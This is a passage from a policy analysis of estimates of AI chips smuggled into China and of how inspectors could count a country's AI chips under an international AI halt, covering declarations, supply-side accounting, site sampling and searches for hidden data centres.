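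The number of chips sold per seller is the weakest input on this side. Grunewald and Fist averaged the cases in news reports and got about 200 chips per seller per year. They used that as the bottom of their range, and the middle is nearly eight times higher. At 200 chips each, 75 sellers would have sold only 15,000 chips in 2024. Grunewald and Fist went higher because journalists have described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may have escaped notice. That is plausible, since one such deal involves at least as many chips as ten small sellers would sell in a year. But they also accept that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which suggests that ordinary sellers are smaller than the reports imply.

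The number of sellers is also uncertain. The Wall Street Journal's reporters made direct contact with only 25 of the 70. Some of the rest may have had nothing to sell, or may have been the same business under another name. With 25 sellers and the same middle values, the 2024 total falls to about 48,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist point out that the count of sellers could also be too low, because large sellers may not advertise.

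They also tried to measure the stock on sale by searching for listings, and found 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implies about 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. They call these data patchy and likely unreliable. Some listings may have been fake, and different sellers may have listed the same chips, so the search is better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

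### Why the combined figure is 660,000

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The median is 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for the other estimate. The combined median is 660,000. This is higher than the weighted average of the two medians, which is below 615,000, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values.

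For example, suppose each side is equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.7 million, so that each has a median of 500,000. The nine equally likely pairs have averages, in thousands, of 200, 350, 350, 500, 950, 950, 1,100, 1,100 and 1,700. The median is now 950,000, because a single high draw is enough to pull up the average. The chances of getting 200,000 and 1.7 million have each fallen from one in three to one in nine.

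Epoch AI acknowledges both effects. Part of the 660,000 therefore comes from how the two estimates were combined, and a reader who prefers the diversion evidence has some reason to use a figure closer to 530,000. The narrower interval is harder to justify. Averaging reduces error when the two estimates are wrong for unrelated reasons, but both depend heavily on what a few newspapers discovered. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, though they are small. Epoch AI also cannot tell how many of the chips the Financial Times saw on sale in mid-2025 were the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore probably too narrow.

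### How the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates compare

The other two main estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist give a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They describe this as an extrapolation from known cases. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives 452,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

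These figures are not directly comparable because one counts chips and the other counts computing power. Epoch AI restated all three estimates in both units, and the table shows the medians. The CNAS chip count appears there as 136,000 rather than 140,000, and the first two figures for ChinaTalk are the CNAS number, which ChinaTalk adopted.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 | H100e through 2025 |
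|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the cumulative ones, again because the distributions are lopsided. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is about 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but over 50% higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were from the fast Blackwell generation, so its average chip counts for 1.7 H100e, against 1.4 in ChinaTalk's figures. The evidence for a high share of Blackwells is fairly good. The Financial Times found the B200 widely on sale, and the Supermicro indictment describes B200s going to China from April 2025.

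ChinaTalk also makes the questionable choice to count the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as 140,000 H100e, reasoning that smugglers would mostly have moved H100s and H200s. But about a third of the chips in that estimate are A100s, which count as only 0.3 H100e each. Using Epoch AI's conversion of 103,000 H100e would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

The three estimates are not independent, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS and runs a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI takes its 2024 seller numbers and its usual sales range from CNAS. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, all gave feedback on Epoch AI's report. If the CNAS sales range is too high, all three estimates are too high. New evidence also moves them together. News of a single case, Supermicro, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025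 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk tried a separate check. One article added up China's chips from every source, and another estimated the total from the computing power Chinese companies would need for their models. Both totals came to roughly 2.8 million H100e. But smuggled chips make up only 16% of that figure, which also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The smuggling estimate could be off by a factor of two and the totals would still roughly agree, since ChinaTalk claims to be right only within an order of magnitude.

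Earlier forecasts were far lower than these estimates. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) forecast that smugglers could move about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 (95% interval 150 to 200,000) if they tried to operate on a large scale and governments took no new measures against them. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000, about 50 times the forecast and above the top of the interval. In the same month as Grunewald and Aird's paper, Fist and Grunewald forecast an even chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times higher.

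In their 2023 paper, Grunewald and Aird anticipated two ways the trade might work. Many shell companies could place small orders, and a few real cloud companies could place large ones and send part of the goods to China. When Grunewald and Fist modelled smuggling in 2024, they gave a 75% chance that only the small orders mattered, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the framework was wrong. They assumed that a dishonest cloud company would divert between 40% and 99% of its chips. Megaspeed would have diverted 37% if all its missing chips went to China.

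### How good is the detection rate?

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its figure partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these closer parallels than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. It adds that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it, since catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments.

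The comparison with tax has a serious weakness. A tax authority can audit random returns to find out how much cheating its ordinary checks miss, and calculate a detection rate from that. Nobody inspects a random sample of AI servers in Malaysia or Thailand, so the number of smugglers who go unnoticed can't be estimated this way. Tax cheats also file returns with the authority that is looking for them, while much of the evidence of chip smuggling is in other countries.

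Enforcement has been thin, which suggests that only a small share of smuggling is detected. According to Grunewald and Fist, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit BIS investigations inside China. Very little smuggling appears in the public record either. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade data were worth about as much as 500 H100s.

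On the other hand, large schemes are probably much easier to detect than small ones, because they need orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars, from one of a handful of suppliers, for data centres that someone may visit. Epoch AI applies a single detection rate to all smuggling. At 25%, this implies about 460,000 H100e of undetected smuggling, more than three times what Supermicro's customer allegedly bought. If investigators instead detect 60% of smuggling on the scale of the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, and 25% of the rest, the discounted total falls from about 610,000 to about 310,000 H100e. If they detect only 10% of the rest, the total still falls, to about 455,000. The median therefore depends heavily on whether other very large schemes remain hidden.

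Some schemes take years to surface. Greg Lui was arrested in October 2026 over servers he allegedly sent to China in 2023 and 2024, and his case is not on Epoch AI's list. At the prices in that case, $300 million would buy about 8,600 chips, which would add at most 3% to the alleged total. If the detection rate for 2024 and 2025 was about 25%, more such cases should emerge, including some much larger ones. If very few do, either the rate was higher or the remaining smugglers are unusually good at hiding.

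Serial numbers could provide a more direct measure of the detection rate. If investigators recorded the serial numbers of banned chips on sale in China and found that a quarter belonged to known schemes, that would suggest they had detected roughly 25% of smuggled chips. The method would work only if the chips on sale were representative of all smuggled chips and smugglers had not altered the serial numbers. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

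### A check from customs records

Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on a detection rate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 comparison in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, because a smuggler has to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials but has less reason to hide it from Chinese ones.

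If the missing $3.2 billion was entirely servers with banned AI chips, it would represent about 130,000 to 180,000 H100e at the manufacturers' prices implied by Epoch AI's case list, or fewer if the Chinese figures reflect the higher prices of smuggled chips. Some of the servers may also have been ordinary, and customs services' figures often differ for innocent reasons, for example because a service credits goods to the country that made them.

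The Supermicro servers allegedly went through Taiwan and Thailand instead. Adding them to the Malaysian figure gives roughly 200,000 to 320,000 H100e. If most of the Malaysian gap is smuggling, the total is therefore unlikely to be far below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The sum does not support a total above a million.

### What happened in 2026?

None of the three estimates goes beyond December 2025, and no comparable figure for 2026 seems to have been published. The trade continued, however. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that in June Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport, in a shipment declared as computer parts. The Keelung prosecutors' allegation that 74 servers reached China is more direct evidence.

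It is unclear whether smuggling rose or fell. Epoch AI suggests that looser controls and the disruption of several large operations may have reduced it. If Beijing let companies buy licensed H200s, these would compete directly with smuggled H100s and H200s, but export controls still ban the faster B200. The November rule on renting may increase demand for smuggled chips by making a lawful alternative harder to use, but it came too late to have had much effect in 2026.

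As a rough guide, if smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's median pace for 2025, another 480,000 H100e would have arrived in 2026, bringing the total to about 1.1 million. At half that pace, the total would be about 900,000. These totals include chips that have since failed, as ChinaTalk says its own total does. Inspectors would be looking for chips that still work, and the number of those must be somewhat lower.

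## How would inspectors count a country's AI chips?

No government appears to have counted another country's AI chips, so any account of a halt census has to draw on proposals. Three are detailed enough to be useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out what one state would have to check to be confident that another was keeping an AI agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants AI development halted, possibly for decades. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes an imagined US-China deal in 2029 and the chip count in the deal's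 first year. The count's figures, which *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports, are assumptions, and the scenario's authors put the chance of their plan happening at between 3% and 15%.

Baker and colleagues adapt their framework from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. To rule out undeclared computing, inspectors have to account for how known data centres use their chips and establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Doing one well does not make up for doing the other badly, because a government that meant to cheat would choose whichever method was less likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations at known sites but only 30% of hidden sites, a cheating government would build a hidden site and face a 30% chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues add that a government could also combine small violations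 of both kinds.

### Declarations

A census would begin with a law requiring owners to report their chips by type, serial number and address. In AI 2040, chip factories and large data-centre owners also publish their big sales and purchases, and analysts from many countries study the lists.

The law would have to set a minimum holding below which owners need not report. In AI 2040, the duty first covers companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e. Within a year, it covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, which the scenario puts at about 2,800 H100e. Baker and colleagues are concerned with clusters of thousands of chips, and suggest that a limit in the hundreds of thousands might be more practical.

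Scher and colleagues are much stricter and would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. A single server with eight B200s, at about 2.5 H100e each, would exceed that limit. The limit is so low partly because their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth the size of the 10^26 run in the earlier example. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a year to do 10^24 operations.

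The reporting limit determines how easily smuggled chips could stay out of the count without anyone lying. If 660,000 H100e were smuggled, which is Epoch AI's median estimate, about 240 companies could hold them all while each stayed just under a limit of 2,800 H100e. With a limit of 16, the chips would have to be spread across more than 41,000 separate places. But the lower limit would also require reports from many universities and small firms, and somebody would have to check them. The Chinese universities that C4ADS found buying restricted chips a few at a time would owe no report in AI 2040, and some would owe none under the MIRI treaty either.

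Declarations would probably capture most of the computing power, because most of it is in a small number of very large data centres whose owners could not plausibly deny having them. They would miss chips whose owners lie or are afraid to report them. A smuggled B200's serial number would point to the buyer abroad who misled Nvidia, so a Chinese company might well keep quiet to protect its supplier. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary declarations would not be enough even if most owners were honest, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips.

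### Matching purchases against sales

Inspectors could check a declaration against records that someone else keeps. This suits AI chips because few companies make them. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the scenario, names Nvidia and Huawei as designers and TSMC, Intel and SMIC as manufacturers. If a data centre left 5,000 lawfully bought chips out of its declaration, the seller's records would still list them, so the owner would need the seller to lie too.

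Analysts would add up these records for each country, a method known as supply-side accounting:

chips unaccounted for = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips retired − chips found

"Found" means inspectors have located the chip, whether or not anyone declared it. Inspectors should do the sum separately for each chip type and convert to H100e afterwards, because otherwise a surplus of old A100s could hide a shortage of B200s.

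Suppose a country has made 300,000 H100e and imported 700,000 under licence. It has exported 50,000 and retired 100,000, and inspectors have found 800,000. That leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. Suppose smugglers have also brought in 200,000 H100e, which the sales records place in another country. The table shows the calculation if inspectors find none of the smuggled chips, and if they find 60,000.

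| H100e | No smuggling | 200,000 smuggled, none found | 200,000 smuggled, 60,000 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made or imported, according to records | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Exported | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Retired | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Found | 800,000 | 800,000 | 860,000 |
| Unaccounted for, by the formula | 50,000 | 50,000 | −10,000 |
| Actually missing | 50,000 | 250,000 | 190,000 |

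If inspectors find none of the smuggled chips, the formula gives the same answer as it does with no smuggling. If they find enough of them, the answer falls below zero. A country can't have a negative number of missing chips, so a negative result would prove that the import records were incomplete. But finding only 30,000 smuggled chips would reduce the remainder from 50,000 to 20,000, and the census would appear to be going well. To avoid this error, analysts would have to trace the serial numbers of the chips inspectors found and add the smuggled ones to the import line. In the last column, that would bring the remainder back to 50,000, still far below the true 190,000.

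The 200,000 smuggled chips would be missing from the country where they are recorded, but a census of only China and the United States would not include that country.

A country could also hide chips by overstating how many it had scrapped. If the country in the example claimed to have scrapped 150,000 H100e instead of 100,000, nothing would be unaccounted for. Inspectors would need to see the scrapped chips or good evidence of their destruction. Honest mistakes also matter, because the remainder is a small difference between large numbers. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other" in its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, which had inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or about 5%. A 5% error in the example's imports and production would be 50,000 H100e, as large as the remainder.

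Matching a buyer's records against the seller's works when the two are independent. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the seller's books repeated the buyer's false claim to be the end user, so the records were not independent. Small purchases are also hard to match. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) points out that US regulators can easily overlook a few GPUs in a large mixed order.

AI 2040 assumes that analysts could not trace about 1% of sales to a final location, mainly because smugglers kept no record of their customers and owners had scrapped some chips. If 2,800 H100e is 0.001% of the world's computing power, the world has about 280 million H100e in the scenario, and 1% of that is 2.8 million. In Alexander's post, analysts trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 4.2 million H100e untraced.

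Neither figure is a measurement. The 1% assumption would look too low for 2025, when smuggled chips were already about 3% of the total on Epoch AI's median estimate, unless analysts could trace most of them. It is more reasonable for 2029, because the 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025 would be only about 0.24% of the scenario's total, and 1% leaves room for about four times that many untraced chips.

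But the percentage of chips traced worldwide is a poor guide to how many one country is hiding. By Epoch AI's figures, China had roughly 8% or 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If China had the same share in the scenario and held all the untraced chips, those chips would be about 12% of its total. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the United States could be confident that audited sites held at least 98.5% of China's chips, but that does not follow from tracing 98.5% of chips worldwide, because smuggling concentrates the untraced ones in China. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever share of the total they make up.

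### Counting chips on site

Inspectors would next visit the declared addresses to see whether the chips were there. They would need access to the buildings, a list of serial numbers and enough time. Reading labels would not be enough, since prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants put serial-number labels on non-working replicas. An inspector could instead have a server run a calculation that only the declared chips could finish in time.

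Nobody could test every server in a large data centre, so inspectors would choose some at random. If a share *f* of the servers are fakes and inspectors test *n* of them, then at a large site:

chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the servers are fakes, testing 59 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5% are fakes, they would have to test about 600 for the same chance. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors who rely on sampling may struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise. In a data centre with 20,000 servers of eight chips each, 0.5% of the servers would hold 800 chips. A government with 50 such sites could hide 40,000 chips by replacing 0.5% of the servers at each, although inspectors would be more likely to find a fake somewhere if they sampled more sites.

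Site visits reveal when an owner no longer has chips it declared. The closest real example is Megaspeed, where Nvidia at first found far fewer chips than the company had imported. Inspectors can also count the same servers twice if owners move them to the next site before the inspectors arrive. To prevent this, inspectors could visit related sites on the same day or put seals on servers they have already counted.

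A site may also hold more chips than its owner declared. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre does, then comparing the estimate with what the owner reports. The same meters could help inspectors count chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. If a site declares 10,000 H100s, it should draw about 14 megawatts when busy. If it drew 21 megawatts, the extra power would be enough to run about 5,000 more.

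The check is rough because newer chips do more work for the same power. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 but draws only about 1.4 times as much power, so 14 megawatts could supply 10,000 H100e if the chips are H100s or about 17,500 H100e if they are B200s. The owner could also leave the undeclared chips switched off while the meters were running.

### Looking for undeclared sites

So far, inspectors have worked from the owners' and suppliers' records. They would need other evidence to find a site that appears in neither set of records.

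Satellite images can show a large data centre being built, along with its cooling equipment and electrical connections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one of several independent checks, because company publications are not a sufficient guide to what is being built. But an image cannot show which chips are inside, and a small cluster in an ordinary office building or warehouse may not be recognisable from above.

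In AI 2040, satellite images lead inspectors to data centres that hold half of the untraced computing power, or about 1.4 million H100e. The two governments then offer money and legal amnesty for the rest. Baker and colleagues expect less of satellites and treat them as a supplement to stronger methods. The scenario's assumption is reasonable if much of the untraced computing power is in a few large data centres, but too optimistic if smugglers sold mainly to many small buyers, as much of the known trade in China suggests.

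The chips may also go to medium-sized sites. The Decoder summarises a Bloomberg investigation into 39 planned data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, whose developers expected to use more than 115,000 H100s or H200s. That averages about 3,000 chips per site, just above the 2,800 H100e at which companies in AI 2040 have to account for their holdings. Each site would need about 4 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest AI data centres use. Inspectors could use the project documents in Bloomberg's evidence to decide where to point a satellite, but the documents describe plans and don't prove that any chips arrived.

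Electricity records could reveal data centres that satellites miss, and Scher and colleagues include power monitoring among their methods for locating chips. A cluster using several hundred megawatts would be hard to explain away, although an aluminium smelter can use that much, and a 4-megawatt cluster could easily pass for a factory. Baker and colleagues base their accounting on chips partly because resources such as electricity have so many other uses. Inspectors would also have to get the records from the inspected country's grid, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them. Nor would the records show smuggled chips that are still in boxes, since those use no electricity.

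People may therefore be the best source of information about small sites. Baker and colleagues discuss programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. All three have precedents and need little new technology. How well they would work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a hidden site, how loyal they are and how well they lie. An intelligence agency can work without the inspected country's permission, but it may be unable to share its evidence without exposing its sources.

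Inspectors may find it easier to learn about smuggled chips than about chips a state has hidden itself, because brokers, freight agents and resellers in several countries handle smuggled chips, and some of them have already talked to prosecutors. A secret government project could rely on fewer and more loyal people. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run data centres probably do not exist yet, but they expect the risk to grow as governments come to see AI as strategically important.

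To confirm a tip, inspectors would need the right to visit an undeclared address at short notice, known as a challenge inspection. The government might refuse. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can be presumed to indicate a violation, and an AI agreement could adopt the same rule. Without it, a refusal would leave inspectors with little more evidence than they had before.

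Using several methods together helps less than it seems to, because a site that escapes one method is likely to escape the others too. A small cluster is harder to see from above, uses less electricity and employs fewer people who might talk. If satellites miss half of all hidden sites and interviews miss 60%, the two together would miss 30% if their failures were unrelated, but they would probably miss more because the failures probably are related.

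### Moving chips to monitored sites

The last stage is to keep the chips where inspectors can watch them. In Alexander's account, the two countries move their chips to licensed data centres, which he calls "whitesites", and each side audits the other's. Auditors in chip factories make sure new chips go there too, so the number of untraced chips does not grow. The largest existing data centres could presumably become monitored sites without any chips being moved.

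No monitoring equipment yet exists that both governments could trust. Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that such equipment would take one or two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that it could be ready "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. The work would include installing special-purpose hardware in data centres and building a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. Until then, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. This would be expensive and intrusive, but it could begin on the first day of a halt.

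Servers could go missing in any shipment, so inspectors would have to count them when they left and again when they arrived. Once the lawful chips are in monitored sites, though, violations are easier to identify, especially with a limit as low as 16 H100e. Inspectors who find 200 B200s in a warehouse do not have to establish who bought them or whether they were declared, because the warehouse is not a monitored site and the chips should not be there.

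### Which steps depend on honest sales records?

Matching purchases against sales depends most on sales records, because a false buyer in the seller's books becomes part of the calculation. Site visits depend on the records only partly. Inspectors can see whether a server works, but they need the records to know whether the owner left any servers out of the declaration. Satellite images, electricity data, interviews and the 16-chip limit do not depend on sales records, so smuggling does not weaken them in the same way.

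But sales records also affect the search indirectly, because inspectors use them to estimate how many chips are still missing. In the earlier example, the formula gives 50,000 H100e unaccounted for when the true number is 250,000. If satellite images and informants led inspectors to 50,000 H100e that had been lawfully imported but never declared, the formula's remainder would fall to zero. The inspectors would then have good reason to stop looking, even though 200,000 H100e were still hidden.

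## Which parts of the count would smuggled chips damage?

Smuggling does little harm to the part of a halt census that checks declared chips. Inspectors can test a B200 in a declared data centre equally well whether it arrived lawfully or in a falsely labelled crate. Smuggling harms the count's completeness in four ways. The total that inspectors start from becomes uncertain. Sales records show the wrong owner or country. People who hold smuggled chips have reasons not to declare them. And the brokers, warehouses and experienced staff who brought the chips in would still be available to hide others after the count.

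### A census at the end of 2025

Suppose a halt had begun on 31 December 2025 and every chip China had acquired still worked. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100e from lawful imports and domestic production, which would be in someone's records. Smugglers had added between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The true total would therefore have been between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100e, with a middle value of 1.86 million.

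If records account for 1.2 million H100e and inspectors find 1.7 million, they know that smugglers brought in at least 500,000. They don't know how many are still hidden. There could be none, if smugglers brought in exactly 500,000, or 1.1 million, if they brought in 1.6 million.

Finding smuggled chips can raise the estimate of how many remain. If inspectors find 1.7 million chips, subtracting them from the earlier median estimate of 1.86 million leaves 160,000 missing. But the find also rules out every total below 1.7 million, and those totals together had about a 30% chance. If the remaining totals keep their relative odds, and Epoch AI's estimate is roughly lognormal, the median estimate rises to about 800,000 H100e for smuggled chips and about 300,000 for missing ones, with about a 30% chance that more than 500,000 are missing. Inspectors could improve on these estimates if they knew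 how thorough their search had been, for instance if they had visited every large site in the country.

Without smuggling, the same census is much easier. Suppose the records again list 1.2 million H100e and could be wrong by 5% either way, about as large as the error Epoch AI corrected in its world total in April 2026. The true total would then be between 1.14 million and 1.26 million. Suppose also that inspectors find 1.1 million, roughly the same share of the middle estimate as before.

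| H100e | With smuggling | No smuggling, 5% record error |
|---|---|---|
| Records support | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Possible true total | 1.49 million to 2.8 million | 1.14 million to 1.26 million |
| Inspectors find | 1.7 million | 1.1 million |
| Still missing | 0 to 1.1 million | 40,000 to 160,000 |

If the government deliberately holds back 300,000 H100e and there has been no smuggling, inspectors who find everything else will count about 900,000, against 1.2 million in the records. Record errors can explain at most 60,000 of the difference, so the government would have to account for the rest. If smugglers had brought in 800,000 H100e and the government held back 300,000 of those, inspectors would find 1.7 million. They would find the same total if smugglers had brought in only 500,000 and the government had declared all of them, or if smugglers had brought in 800,000 and private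 dealers were holding 300,000 without the government's knowledge. The uncertainty created by smuggling is therefore large enough to hide a government's cheating.

This cover works only for the smuggled chips. If the government held back 300,000 H100e that China had imported lawfully, the total might still come to 1.7 million, but the sellers' lists would include chips that inspectors had not been shown. Inspectors should therefore keep two tallies. One checks the recorded chips against a list, and smuggling barely affects it, although the lists for chips made in China come from Chinese companies. The other covers smuggled chips, for which no Chinese list exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* names the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of checking an AI agreement, and this challenge applies to the second tally. Inspectors could show that the declaration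 was incomplete by finding a single hidden cluster, but they could not show that it was complete however many empty warehouses they searched.

Estimates of the smuggled share of China's AI chips differ. Epoch AI's median estimate is about a third of China's stock. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. If the share were 1%, inspectors could almost ignore smuggling, but at 40% a total based on records would be nearly useless.

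### Records that name the wrong owner

Smuggled chips do appear in sales records, but the records list them under buyers in Malaysia, Thailand, Taiwan or the United States. The records get worse after the first sale. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, who said that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips would go after their first export. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. An analyst with only the sales records would presumably have placed those chips in India.

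False names can also enter the records at the factory. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports the allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If that is right, TSMC's own records listed the wrong customer.

Smuggling weakens one estimate of the most chips anyone could be hiding. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's ownership data, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But servers that a front company ordered and sent on to China could count as traced. The limit may still be about right,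 because most of the 15.7 million probably belong to very large firms with little reason to resell, but it depends on those firms being honest.

Wrong records could also cast suspicion on the wrong government. Hao Global, the Houston reseller, bought its chips from a supplier in North Carolina, so an American sales list would still show them in the United States. Chinese inspectors checking that list would find chips missing and might wonder whether Washington was hiding them. The 1,776 H100s that reached China in that case are a tiny fraction of American holdings. The gaps in Southeast Asia would be much larger, and a government there that had agreed to join the count could be asked to account for servers that left years before.

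Chips sold lawfully to China can also be diverted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the conditions on licensed H200s are hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. But inspectors would know that those chips had entered the country, and could ask the first buyer where they went.

The solution is fairly simple for new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer and period of storage along the supply chain. If firms had started this in 2022, a diverted server would have left a visible gap in the records. Records that began on the first day of a halt could not establish who had owned an H100 since 2024.

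### Why holders would keep quiet

Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so a company there that owns some has probably broken no Chinese law. Its problem is with the US government, whose export rules its suppliers broke. In a US-China halt, both governments would read the company's chip declarations. According to a United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025), physical chips are suitable for verification because governments can control and restrict them. The brief adds that this also makes chips contested, since some countries already enforce export controls.

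So far American prosecutors have mainly charged middlemen, and most of the Chinese buyers remain unnamed. A declaration would name them, which would give investigators a link they have lacked. It would also make foreign travel riskier for the buyers' executives if prosecutors believed the executives had known about the scheme.

The US government also tries to seize smuggled chips, and is seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s from one of the Florida group's disrupted attempts (Fortune, 2026). American agents can't seize a server in Guangzhou, but an owner who has seen cases like this may not want to send his servers to a monitored site where some of the inspectors are American.

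Many companies would worry more about their future supply. BIS can put a company on its Entity List, as it did with Huawei in 2019, and suppliers then need a licence to sell it controlled goods. Since January 2026 a Chinese company has also needed export compliance procedures to buy H200s lawfully, and admitting that it owns smuggled chips would be unlikely to help its application. A large cloud company therefore has more to lose by declaring smuggled chips than a Shenzhen dealer who would not get a licence anyway.

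Holders other than importers of restricted H20s may also want to hide chips from Beijing. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said that the Communist Party's policy was apparently to promote domestic chips even if that caused shortages. A state-owned company that had filled its data centre with B200s might find that embarrassing to report, though it had done nothing illegal.

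Owners of smuggled chips would also have reasons to declare them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their chips and go on using them for permitted work, such as running finished models for customers, as long as the chips were in monitored facilities. A company that sells computing power would struggle to operate in secret because it needs customers, staff and a large electricity supply. Declaring might well be the better choice for such a company, especially if Washington promised not to use the declarations in court.

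The missing chips would therefore be unrepresentative of smuggled chips as a whole. Companies with large working clusters would probably declare more often than dealers with unsold servers. Military-linked buyers might stay silent to keep their work secret, whatever the legal risk. C4ADS found that most of the universities and institutes in its sample had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, although their purchases were small.

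The effect on the count could be modest or very large, depending on how many smuggled chips their holders declare. If smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e and holders declared 80% of them, about 130,000 would be missing from the declaration. If holders declared half, 330,000 would be missing. Nobody has surveyed holders on whether they would declare their chips, and their answers would depend heavily on the terms of the halt.

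### What the trade leaves behind

Even a perfect census would cover only a single day, and the smugglers would still have their contacts, warehouses and methods afterwards. Some also have practice at deceiving inspectors. The best-known example is the replica servers in the Supermicro case. The broker William's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the installation, according to a press account quoted by Epoch AI. The inspection apparently did not stop the diversion, since the order still appears on Epoch AI's list of diversions.

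*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, compares the chip trade with the spyware market, which brokers and resellers have reportedly helped expand despite regional export controls and trade bans. It also argues that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

However, a halt would change which chips brokers could sell. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. Brokers would then have only older chips to sell, plus any they could steal or remove from monitored sites. To prevent such removals, Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to the major data centres on the first day.

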